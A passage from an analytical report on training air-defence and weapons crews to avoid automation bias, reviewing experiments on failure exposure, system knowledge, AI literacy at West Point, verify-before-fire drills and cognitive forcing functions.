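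With 23 people, the equal error rates are compatible with a true difference of up to about 35 percentage points in either direction, so they do not prove that exposure to misses had no effect on commission errors. The case for failure-specific learning rests more on the complementary results of the two experiments. False diagnoses in training led people to check diagnoses but did not improve their monitoring of the alarm, whereas missed alarms improved monitoring but not the checking of diagnoses.

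Bahner and colleagues consider it desirable for operators to become more wary only of the functions they have seen fail, and this fits the definition of calibrated trust. But it means instructors have to make every function fail at least once. Otherwise, a Patriot crew that has seen a false missile label may check missile labels more carefully but still assume that the computer has identified every threatening track.

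However, Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray found in 1996 that distrust spread from one function of a system to another, as Bahner and colleagues acknowledge. If distrust does spread, instructors could stage fewer kinds of failure, but crews would be more likely to under-trust functions that work well.

### One early failure, followed for two hours

The largest of these experiments tested how long the effect of a single failure lasts once the aid is correct again. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first reported it in *Misuse of automation* in 2010, and Manzey and colleagues gave a fuller account in 2012. The researchers randomly assigned 88 engineering students to four groups of 22.

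The students practised finding faults by hand for about four hours, and on another day they had to pass a 45-minute test of that skill. On the third day, they worked with a version of AFIRA that carried out the whole repair once they had confirmed its diagnosis. The researchers told them that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and that they should always cross-check it.

Two of the groups received a false diagnosis at the start of the session, and the other two did not. All the groups then received a run of correct diagnoses, either five over half an hour or 20 over two hours, followed by a false one. Everybody expected five half-hour blocks, so nobody could guess when the session would end. The table shows how many people in each group followed the final false diagnosis.

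| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Participants who had already experienced one automation failure made over 75% fewer commission errors. This is the best evidence in the series that exposure prevents the kind of mistake that matters most in a firing decision, but it is fragile. With one more error in the exposed groups, the result would not have been statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

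Most of the difference also came from the short sessions, with six errors against none. After two hours, the count was three against two. Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, and with 22 people in a group, the gap may well have shrunk by chance. But the error counts alone are not enough to show that the benefit lasted two hours.

The checking scores are better evidence for that. In the two-hour groups, people who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify each correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for people who had not. The gap did not narrow significantly from the first half-hour to the last.

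Trust followed a different pattern. Participants rated their trust in AFIRA on a ten-point scale before each block and at the end. Both two-hour groups started with high trust. In the group without an early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, then fell slightly below its starting level after the false diagnosis at the end. In the group with an early failure, trust fell sharply at once and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next ten but did not reach the other group's level. The second failure lowered it again, though by less than the first. Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the early failure.

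People came to trust the aid again but kept checking it. For an instructor this is close to ideal, because a crew needs confidence in its system to use it at all. It is also another reason not to judge a course by a questionnaire about trust. By the end of the two hours, anyone looking only at the ratings would have thought the lesson was wearing off, even though the clicks showed that people were still checking. An experiment this short cannot show whether the effect would last for weeks or months.

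The same experiment suggests that a lesson about one kind of fault can spread to others within the same function. The students had learned to identify seven kinds of fault, and one false diagnosis made them check more over the next 20 faults, which presumably included several other kinds. If so, instructors would need to stage only some of the possible wrong labels.

Experiencing failures could also leave people suspicious of an aid that is nearly always right. That does not seem to have happened here, since trust mostly recovered and people who had met an early failure took no measurably longer to decide. However, neither report of the experiment gives the rate at which each group rejected correct diagnoses, which would settle the question and is needed to calculate d′.

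The checking scores make better judgement a more likely explanation than greater suspicion. These participants opened more of the data that could prove a diagnosis right or wrong, which they would not have needed to do to reject it out of suspicion alone.

Bad advice does not reliably have this effect. In Peters and Scharlau's 2025 picture-sorting experiment, reported trust rose after a run of bad advice. The task differs from the Berlin one in too many ways to say why the results differed. People may need to see clearly that the advice was wrong, as they could in Berlin when a repair failed.

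### Looking without seeing

Checking more does not always help, because people can look at data that contradict an aid without taking them in. The Berlin researchers first suspected this in an experiment with 56 engineering students, which Manzey and colleagues also report. One group of 14 worked without an aid. The other three groups used versions of AFIRA that automated different amounts of the repair. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

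Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its false diagnosis. Of the 14 without an aid, 13 identified the fault correctly. The fault was therefore well within the students' ability, and the false diagnosis misled many of those who had the aid. The proportion who followed it did not differ significantly with how much of the repair the aid carried out.

Incomplete checking explained only seven of the 18 errors. The other 11 people had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was false, but accepted it anyway. The logged viewing times suggest that they did not notice the conflict. People who caught the error spent much longer than usual on each reading, while people who followed the diagnosis spent no longer than they did when AFIRA was right.

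The researchers built the 88-student experiment partly to test this idea. The moment a participant accepted or rejected the final false diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the participant answered questions about which readings they had opened and what those had shown. Eleven people had followed the false diagnosis:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened all of them but could not correctly report what they had seen.
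- One had opened all of them, reported the contradiction accurately and followed the aid anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

Three of the four who could not report the readings said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if AFIRA's diagnosis had been right. It had actually been far below normal. Among the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling what they had checked.

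Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. The participants performed the check they had learned but had stopped thinking about what it showed. The questionnaire cannot fully prove this, because someone might have read the flow correctly, accepted the diagnosis, and a few seconds later misremembered it as the number the diagnosis implied. The timing data from the earlier experiment make that less likely, since those participants did not pause over the contradictory readings even while looking at them.

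Only four people in the larger experiment made this error, too few to estimate how common it is. But it matters for measuring training, because a crew that looks at information without taking it in would score perfectly on clicks or eye movements. An evaluator would have to ask the crew what the screen had shown or count the wrong recommendations they accepted. The error also explains how a crew could open the altitude window on a climbing airliner, as their procedure required, and still report a descending fighter. Nobody can tell whether this happened aboard the Vincennes, where there was no log of where the sailors looked and the stress was far greater than in the experiment.

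Failure exposure may help with this too. In the 88-student experiment, it reduced commission errors by more than the modest increase in checking would suggest. So people who had experienced a failure once may have read the data more carefully as well as opening more of it, but the numbers are too small to tell.

### Why a review could conclude that training does not work

In 2010, the year the 88-student results first appeared, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Manzey wrote that review with Raja Parasuraman, who had studied complacency since the early 1990s. On a close reading, Manzey's own experiments mostly do not contradict its conclusion.

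The Berlin results support the review's point about instructions. Every participant had been told that the aid could fail and that they should check it, but eight in ten of the warned group overlooked the first silent fault in one experiment, and more than four in ten followed the false diagnosis in another.

They also support the review's statement that simple practice does not cure complacency. Practice with an aid that is always right only prolongs the first feedback loop. In the 56-student experiment, people with an aid opened fewer and fewer of the useful but non-essential readings as the session went on, but kept opening most of the essential ones.

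Two of the 44 people who had experienced an early failure still followed a false diagnosis, so exposure did not entirely prevent the bias, but it may have removed most of the errors. Manzey and colleagues recommend that designers of training consider giving trainees practical experience of failures, and they cite the 2010 review in support.

In other respects the review is broader than the experiments. It found automation bias in experts and in teams, while the Berlin participants were students who worked alone and had known the system for a few days. An experienced Patriot operator may have seen thousands of correct labels, so one staged failure might affect the operator less than it affected a student who had seen five or 20. Manzey and colleagues similarly caution that habits that take months or years to form in a real job had only a few hours to form in their laboratory.

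### From the simulator to a firing decision

The argument for giving weapons crews this training has three steps: a crew that has experienced a failure will check the automation more, checking will expose wrong labels, and the crew will then hold fire on friendly aircraft while still engaging real attackers. The experiments support the first step well, support the second in one setting, and provide no evidence for the third.

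Checking worked in the simulator because the readings unambiguously contradicted any false diagnosis from AFIRA, and a trained person who opened them and paid attention could see that. The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had no such data, since the missing IFF reply was consistent with the system's wrong classification of the aircraft. More checking of the same screen might only have made the crew more confident in it. Exposure to automation failures would have helped if it had led them to seek information elsewhere, such as from the neighbouring battery, but no Berlin experiment tested whether exposure has that effect.

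Checking also takes time. In the 56-student experiment, participants with an aid took an average of 21 to 29 seconds after the alarm to issue a correct repair order. That would fit within the minute the British board of inquiry thought the Patriot crew had, but not within the ten seconds Hawley allowed.

Instructors also have to decide how often the automation should fail in training. In the experiment with missed alarms, the aid missed two of ten faults in training and failed on three of 14 in the test, so the exposed group had learned roughly the right failure rate. Even in the longest sessions of the 88-student experiment, the aid was wrong at least once in about 20 diagnoses. A weapons aid might be wrong once in 1,000. A crew that trained with one failure in five could think its system is far less reliable than it is, and hesitate over a real missile. The finding that a single failure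 changed checking for two hours suggests that instructors can keep staged failures rare.

Keeping the failures rare may also help stop them from becoming routine through rehearsal. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied human error in complex systems, identified this problem, and Hawley and colleagues feared it in Patriot exercises. A crew that handles a rehearsed failure well may have learned only to spot that scenario.

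The Berlin experiments also have this problem. In the 88-student experiment, the early failure and the final one were both false diagnoses, so the exposed groups had already met the kind of failure they faced at the end. In the experiment with missed alarms, the exposed group faced a kind of failure that its training had not included, and the training made no visible difference. About three-quarters of the participants followed the false diagnosis, with or without the exposure. Hawley's account of Patriot crews who still got into trouble in off-script tests fits this pattern.

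## Teaching operators how the automation works

A crew that has seen its computer mislabel a descending aircraft may learn to watch for descending aircraft, but the Berlin experiments suggest that the crew would be no better prepared for a different kind of failure. Teaching the crew why the computer makes mistakes could prepare them for more kinds of failure, because one cause can produce many mistakes, including some that no instructor has thought to stage. Patriot soldiers and the psychologists who studied them have both asked for more of this teaching. However, it has less experimental support than failure exposure, and some of the evidence is against it.

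### Procedure, system knowledge and AI education

"Understanding the automation" can mean at least three things, which call for different lessons.

Operating procedure covers which settings to change, when, and in what order. An operator who knows it can switch modes, query a track and send a report on time. According to Drzymala and colleagues, Patriot training and evaluation treat system operation mainly as procedure.

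System knowledge means understanding how a particular system reaches its outputs and where it fails. In 2003, a Patriot operator with good system knowledge would have known that a friendly aircraft beginning its descent could meet the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile.

General AI education covers how AI systems typically work and fail. An officer might learn, for instance, that image-recognition models often do worse on scenes unlike their training data. The officer would then have reason to expect weak spots in a new targeting aid, but would not know where they are.

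A person can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. In an example from the Patriot interviews, a soldier knows which tabs to adjust after a certain message but not how that affects the system's performance. A cadet who can explain how a neural network learns may know nothing about Patriot's missile criteria. So evidence that AI education works doesn't show that teaching system knowledge works, although people often cite it that way.

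### From knowledge to a firing decision

The argument for teaching system knowledge has three premises:

- Operators learn the conditions in which the aid tends to fail.
- During an engagement, they recognise those conditions in time.
- They act on what they recognise, by checking the label or holding fire, and they go on relying on the aid in other conditions.

If all three hold, operators develop situation-specific trust, a form of calibrated trust that an instructor could teach. They learn to recognise the contexts in which the automation's recommendations are suspect, and they trust it elsewhere. Hawley and colleagues take the idea from two late-1990s papers that Raja Parasuraman co-wrote.

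In an invented example, an aid labels 1,000 tracks as hostile missiles over a long series of exercises, and reviewers later work out which labels were wrong.

| Situation | Labels | Wrong labels | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track on a ballistic arc from enemy territory | 900 | 2 | 99.8% |
| Track descending along the route friendly aircraft use to return to base | 100 | 18 | 82% |
| All tracks | 1,000 | 20 | 98% |

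A crew that knows only the overall figure of 98% has to check all 1,000 labels to find the 20 mistakes, or one in every 50 checks. A crew that knows about the return route can check just the 100 labels for tracks on that route and find 18 of the 20. More than one check in six then turns up a mistake, so checking is much less likely to feel pointless. The crew can also react at once to a track on a ballistic arc, but it will probably miss the two mistakes among those tracks.

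If this crew rejected every label on the return route, without opening a window on the screen, it would reject 90% of the wrong labels and about 8% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.7. No commander would accept that policy, because it would let through 82 real missiles. But it shows that knowing when the automation is likely to fail could improve crews' judgement and not only make them more suspicious, provided that they can use that knowledge.

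Crews need someone who knows the failure conditions to teach them. Hawley and colleagues summarise Lee and See as saying that training should cover how reliable the system is, the mechanisms behind its failures, and how the situation interacts with its technical characteristics. Hawley and colleagues conclude that developers and users must be "brutally honest" about reliability and must test a system to its limits. A service can have this knowledge and still not teach it. Patriot's testers, for example, had found misclassifications that operator training never covered.

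Honest testing would not uncover everything either. Hawley and colleagues cite two of Rasmussen's reasons: instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody knows about, and even when engineers have predicted a fault, they may not know how the system will behave until it happens. A software upgrade can also make earlier training wrong by removing some failure conditions and creating others.

It is harder to teach operators how an aid works when the aid uses AI. An instructor can show operators a rule-based classifier's criteria, but a model that has learned from examples has no such list, so the instructor can only describe where it did badly in tests. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) adds that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs rather than obvious breakdowns.

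Recognising the conditions is a different ability from knowing them. Hawley and colleagues distinguish knowledge ("knowing about") from skill ("knowing how to do") and think classroom teaching is inadequate for skills. They cite air-defence research which found that people need to learn how to apply their knowledge consistently when making complex judgements. An operator could get full marks on a written test about the return route and still not notice that a track on a crowded screen was on that route. The system may not even show the necessary cue. Hawley and colleagues report the psychologist Gary Klein's warning that automation often filters information in ways that keep even experts from finding what they need.

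In the Tornado shootdown, a crew that knew how broad the missile criteria were would have had a reason to doubt the label. But to act on that doubt, it would also have had to suspect, with little time and poor communications, that the track was a returning aircraft.

People who recognise a problem do not always act on it. One participant in the 88-student Berlin experiment followed the aid even though a reading contradicted it, and afterwards reported that reading correctly. A weapons crew also needs to know what it may do instead of firing, and its own safety may be at stake.

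All three steps have to work, so if each works four times in five, the whole chain works only about half the time. That may be why Hawley and colleagues, who recommended this training, doubted that even well-prepared operators could manage situation-specific trust. They do cite one encouraging result. Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder (2005) found that people can cope with imperfect automation if they know beforehand what its imperfections are and where they come from. According to the same researchers, an aid that is right less than 75% of the time is worse than none. By that measure, the labels on the return route in the example would be only just worth having.

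### What Patriot soldiers taught themselves

The soldiers whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed ranked poor understanding of the system as the most damaging of eight problems. The interviewers also asked each soldier to name the one skill that would most improve supervisory control. Some named two, so there were 31 answers. The largest group, with eight answers, was about knowing, understanding and applying the system. Seven answers were about critical or adaptive thinking, and six were about acquiring, retaining and memorising knowledge, which the soldiers connected to the huge amount of reading they had to do to keep up with the system.

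They argue that knowing why the system acts lets an operator notice when something looks odd and question it. If a maintenance fault has weakened Patriot's ability to identify threats, an operator who doesn't understand the fault's effect will assume that the labels are as reliable as before. Following procedure offers little protection, because the operator can carry out every step correctly and still get a wrong label. The soldiers also wanted to work out what they called the "third and fourth order effects" of an action, meaning its later, indirect consequences.

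The interviewees had learned much of what they knew about Patriot on their own, particularly on deployments, when they had the time and equipment to study the system in depth. Learning to interpret its behaviour, especially in adverse conditions, took a lot of training after the Army had certified them. Those who spoke as operators had worked with Patriot for an average of 2.9 years, and the trainers for 13. Units relied on experienced people to coach the others informally, and lost that expertise when those people left. Drzymala and colleagues therefore recommended teaching operators why the system behaves as it does, with an emphasis on its limits, and thought this would help more than adding procedures.

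A drawback of learning on deployment, which the soldiers did not mention, is that a reliable system rarely fails, so they have few failures to learn from. Hawley and colleagues warn that trainees who are not given an accurate mental model, an internal picture of how the system works, will build their own, which may be wrong. Patriot crews in 2003 had a mental model of this kind. They believed that the computer would not confuse an aircraft with a missile, and this belief fitted almost everything they had seen.

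The interviews are good evidence about how soldiers learn, but weak evidence about whether understanding the system reduces over-trust, because nobody measured whether the soldiers who understood Patriot best were also the least likely to accept a wrong label. The 2010 review's findings about experts are a reason not to assume they were.

### Explanations that increase reliance

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) provides the main evidence against this kind of teaching. In three studies, Cameron University students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill and said whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. At first, the students considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even if it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Students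 who were given the explanation trusted the aid and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

The explanation helped by reducing under-trust of reliable aids. But overall, it seems to have changed how readily people rejected advice more than how well they could tell good advice from bad.

People may forgive an error with a known cause because it seems less alarming than an unexplained one. Operators can take "It sometimes mistakes shadows for people" as an excuse for the aid as easily as a warning about it. It works as a warning only if it leads them to look again at particular slides, such as those with deep shadows. The students learned why the aid might err, but they did not practise spotting the slides on which it would. The result is therefore stronger evidence against lectures on why an aid fails than against practice in recognising the conditions in which it fails.

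It also raises a problem for failure exposure. An instructor who gives a crew a satisfying explanation of a staged failure, in the kind of review Hawley and colleagues wanted, could undo some of the extra checking that the failure produced. The Berlin experiments did not test this combination. A cautious instructor might end the review by asking what else the same fault could cause, so that the crew still has something to look for.

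More recent work on AI advice is mostly about explanations shown with each recommendation, not training. Such explanations tend to support the recommendation, whereas a lesson about failure conditions is meant to give operators reasons for doubt. Still, the results show how easily an explanation can persuade people without informing them. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people made decisions about educational tutoring with help from an AI. Showing them the AI's written reasoning made them more likely to go wrong when the AI was wrong, while highlighting within the text made no measurable difference.

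*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) allows a fuller check because it reports how people responded to both right and wrong advice. The AI's advice was right in 75% of trials, and the researchers varied how much the display showed of the basis for that advice.

| | One display (C1) | Another display (C4) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Right advice rejected | 32.2% | 22.6% |
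| d′ | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Threshold c | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The d′ and threshold values follow from the two rejection rates. People who saw the second display accepted more correct and more incorrect advice, and their ability to tell the two apart hardly changed. Across all the study's displays, richer ones did not help people tell correct advice from incorrect.

None of the participants in these studies had taken a course on the conditions in which the aid fails, so teaching operators how it works may still help. But given these results, it is risky to assume that operators who can explain the aid will rely on it more wisely. A course needs to test operators both in the conditions it has taught and in others.

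### Does general education about AI help?

Teaching operators about AI in general is cheaper than teaching them how a particular system works, because one course can serve every branch of a service and does not go out of date with each software upgrade. The evidence for general AI education comes mainly from surveys built around a simple targeting task.

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an aircraft identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. The samples were representative in seven of the countries and urban in China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They did five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then identified ten more aircraft with parts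 of the picture hidden, and had seven or ten seconds for each.

After a participant's first answer, an adviser usually offered an identification, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. They randomized whether the advice was right. The first answers provided the same kind of baseline that Peters and Scharlau had.

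Automation bias was highest among people with a little background in AI, rather than declining steadily as background increased. This pattern resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject are especially overconfident about it. If individuals follow the same pattern as they learn about AI, a short introductory course could bring a complete novice to the level of knowledge at which over-trust is most likely.

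That is far from certain, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in background and did not teach anyone. Their index of AI background gave two-fifths of the weight to familiarity, such as having heard about AI from friends or the news, two-fifths to experience using it, and only one-fifth to knowledge. They gave knowledge a low weight because their quiz was so hard that just 25 of the 9,000 people answered it correctly. The survey therefore provides little evidence about people who know the subject well.

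#### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment with cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which trains Army officers. The academy teaches all its cadets some AI, including how to work with it responsibly. The researchers emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger.

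The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (statistical model) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
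| Rejected right AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Taken at face value, the last row would make this result even more encouraging, because it suggests that cadets avoided commission errors without rejecting more good advice.

The 229 rejections of good advice in the last row seem to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, because the researchers counted someone as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. About half of the cadets' 516 rounds had right advice, so 229 real rejections would mean that they turned down nearly nine in ten pieces of good advice. That is hard to believe of people who identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. If the count does include cadets who were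 already right, the figures do not show how often either group rejected good advice, and d′ cannot be calculated.

The advice was also unusual in being right only about half the time, since four of the eight kinds of adviser gave right answers and four gave wrong ones. Someone who ignored it would have done no worse on average. Cadets' reluctance to change their answers was therefore an advantage, but with an aid that is right 95% of the time, the same reluctance might do more harm than good.

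#### Whether the training made the difference

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that the cadets' training appears to make appropriate use of AI more likely, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The experiment randomized the advice, but not who became a cadet or took AI lessons. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), nevertheless presents the effect of training as a finding.

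The two groups differed in many other ways. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public, and the public sample came from nine countries. The surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT and similar systems came into wide use during that time. The researchers argue that the aircraft task stayed the same and that the average person's knowledge of AI probably changed little. But they accept that greater exposure to AI tools since 2022 partly explains the cadets' higher scores on AI background.

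A difference in skill could also explain the gap. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two options. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has little to lose by taking advice, especially from an adviser they believe to be well tested, so some of the public's errors may not have been over-trust. The cadets had better reason to stick to their own answers. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores in their statistical model, which suggests that skill is not the whole explanation. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, since nearly one in five people who guessed every time would get at least four right.

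The model gives a more direct reason to doubt that AI education was responsible. Cadets scored much higher than the public on AI background, 0.41 against 0.25 on a scale from zero to one. If that background had protected them, people with more of it should have followed wrong advice less often. But in the model of the 870 rounds with wrong advice, AI background had no significant effect, and the small estimated effect was toward following wrong advice more often.

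The cadets were also just as cautious with human advice. Counting right and wrong advice together, they changed their answer in 6.5% of cases when the adviser was an AI and 6.1% when it was a human analyst. The public's rates were 12.1% and 11.1%, so the cadets' rate was a little over half the public's with either adviser. If lessons about AI had made the difference, that ratio should have been clearly lower with the AI adviser. General confidence in their own judgement fits the results better, and it could come from military training, from the way West Point selects its students or from being good at the task.

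One result does fit what the academy says it teaches. Cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction. Considering a system's test record is a useful habit for anyone deciding how far to trust it. It could not help in this experiment because the researchers' description of the adviser had no bearing on whether its advice was right.

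Horowitz told Defense One that the results suggest training against automation bias could work, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets were also at the start of their careers, and none had spent years watching a weapon system work almost without error.

#### Trials of AI literacy

Experiments that teach only some participants about AI avoid many of these problems. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people learned about language models by playing the part of one in training, while a control group of 133 did not. Afterwards, people in the role-play group rated their own AI literacy higher, averaging 55.2 points against 51.4 in the control group, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations.

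So a short lesson can make people feel that they know more about AI, but that feeling is not a reliable sign that they will catch its mistakes. AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice in the West Point experiment, and a little knowledge may make people overconfident. The aircraft task would be a better test of a lesson. West Point could give an AI lesson to a random half of a class before the task and to the other half afterwards, then count how often each half followed wrong advice and how often it rejected right advice.

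## Drills that require a check before firing

Operators who know that an aid makes mistakes must still decide to look for them during an engagement, when they have other work to do and have seen a long run of correct labels. A verify-before-engage drill removes that decision by having the crew repeat a defined check before weapons release until it becomes routine. A defined check is one that an instructor can tell the crew has done, such as reading out the track's altitude and saying whether it is climbing, rather than a general instruction to "be careful".

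### Kinds of check

Drills differ in where the second opinion comes from, and so in the mistakes they can stop.

| Drill | What the crew does | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge first | An operator identifies the track from its height, speed and other data before seeing the computer's label | A wrong label that the data contradict | A wrong label that the data support |
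| Consult a named source | An operator asks a particular outside source, such as a neighbouring battery | A wrong label caused by faulty data in the crew's own system | A mistake that the source shares |
| Second person confirms | Another crew member has to agree before release | A misread number or the wrong track selected | A fault in the screen that both people are reading |
| State the reason aloud | Whoever orders the shot says which data make the track hostile | A decision that rests on the label alone | A good reason built on bad data |

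These drills all begin when someone is about to fire, so they can stop only commission errors. If the aid fails to mark an attacker, nobody prepares to fire at it, so nobody runs the drill. Catching these omission errors requires a separate routine, such as checking the unmarked tracks every few minutes.

A crew can confirm a report and state a reason for firing in one step. On the Vincennes, the officer who advised the captain did not look at his own console before passing on a report that the aircraft was descending. If a rule had required him to read the altitude aloud from that console before any launch, he would have done both, and the captain would probably have heard the correct figure.

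### Instructions, crews and accountability

The easiest approach is to order people to verify. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes two experiments in which such an order had little effect. Students worked in a simulated cockpit, where they kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. An automated aid announced most events and told them how to respond. Six times it missed an event, and six times it gave a wrong instruction. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could check any instruction against them on the same screen.

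The first experiment, with 80 students, measured how much harm the aid did. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. They relied on it too much even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

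In the second experiment, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. Before flying, they received one of three kinds of training.

| What the students learned | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| They could verify the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must verify the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
| They must verify, and people tend to make omission and commission errors when they have an aid | 2.59 |

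The difference between "could" and "must" was small enough to be due to chance. The lesson about the two errors significantly reduced commission errors, by about a third compared with the ordinary training. Students who took the lesson still followed more than four in ten of the wrong instructions.

Nothing reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. A trained person can check a wrong instruction, but a missing one doesn't prompt a check. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, but this did not change the number of either kind of error.

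Like failure exposure, the short lesson reduced automation bias without preventing it. It worked better than the general call for scepticism in Peters and Scharlau's experiment, perhaps because Skitka's students learned which errors to expect and what to do about them. But Skitka doesn't report how many correct instructions each group ignored, so the lesson may have worked partly by making students more suspicious. The students also flew right after the lesson.

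Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error. One student in each pair flew and pressed all the buttons, while the other helped monitor the screen and worked through multiplication problems. Each could assume that the other was watching. Skitka cites earlier research on this kind of social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort on a shared task. The finding is a concern for a Patriot control station, where two people also work side by side. However, the second student did not have to confirm each response before the first acted. The experiment is therefore evidence against adding a person, but not much of a test of a drill that gives that person a required step.

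A later experiment in the series helps explain why people follow wrong instructions. Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. The students first had to correctly identify what the computer recommended and what the gauges implied. They then chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the problem that varied the stated reliability of each source. On average, they showed no preference for the computer and generally chose the more reliable source.

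Skitka concludes that people commit these errors because they fail to look at the other information, not because they look at it and discount it. The Berlin experiments complicate this, since some participants opened the contradictory readings without taking them in. But Skitka's students had to report what each source showed before they could choose, which is close to a drill of stating the data aloud. The study is therefore the best support for such a drill, although answering questions about an imaginary aircraft is much easier than flying one.

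Another way to try to make people check is to hold them responsible, but when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, imposed accountability on airline pilots in simulated flights, it did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes the same pattern in students and commercial pilots. Conscientious people may both feel responsible and check more, so the pattern does not show that a commander can make operators check more by holding them responsible.

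*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies, including a 2023 experiment by Kupfer and colleagues on choosing job candidates. Participants who had learned about possible AI errors checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly, while stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect. A briefing on how the system's labels go wrong is therefore likely to help a weapons crew more than a reminder of who is responsible for the shot.

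### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Interface designers have gone further than instructions by withholding the machine's answer until the person completes a required step. They call such steps cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, with their checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

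Much of the later work on deciding before seeing advice builds on *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). In this online study, 199 people saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. They got advice from a simulated AI that recognised that ingredient 75% of the time. In the plain designs, the advice and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, participants saw the advice only after giving an answer, which they could then revise, after waiting 30 seconds, or after clicking a button.

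When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants followed it 48% of the time in the forcing designs and 64% of the time in the plain ones. The difference was not significant on a stricter measure that also counted the replacement they chose. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having participants decide first over making them wait half a minute.

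Wrong advice still made people much less accurate, even with the forced step. On meals that the AI got wrong, people with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the forcing designs and 8% for people using the plain designs.

A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that participants rejected correct advice about the ingredient about 33% of the time in the forcing designs and 28% in the plain ones. On those figures, d′, which measures how well participants told correct advice from wrong advice, rises from about 0.2 in the plain designs to 0.5 in the forcing designs, while the threshold for rejecting advice falls from about 0.5 to 0.2. The forced step therefore seems to have made participants somewhat better at judging advice and somewhat more suspicious of it, while leaving their judgement poor.

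Later tests have given mixed results. Romeo and Conti describe a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw the AI's answer before judging were more likely to go along with it when it was wrong. In a 2023 study of medical diagnosis by Cabitza and colleagues, seeing the AI's answer first improved accuracy overall but made doctors more likely to repeat its mistakes. Doctors who judged first tended to cling to their own view if the AI disagreed and to trust it too much if it agreed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment in which three forcing steps all failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The steps failed particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding thought.

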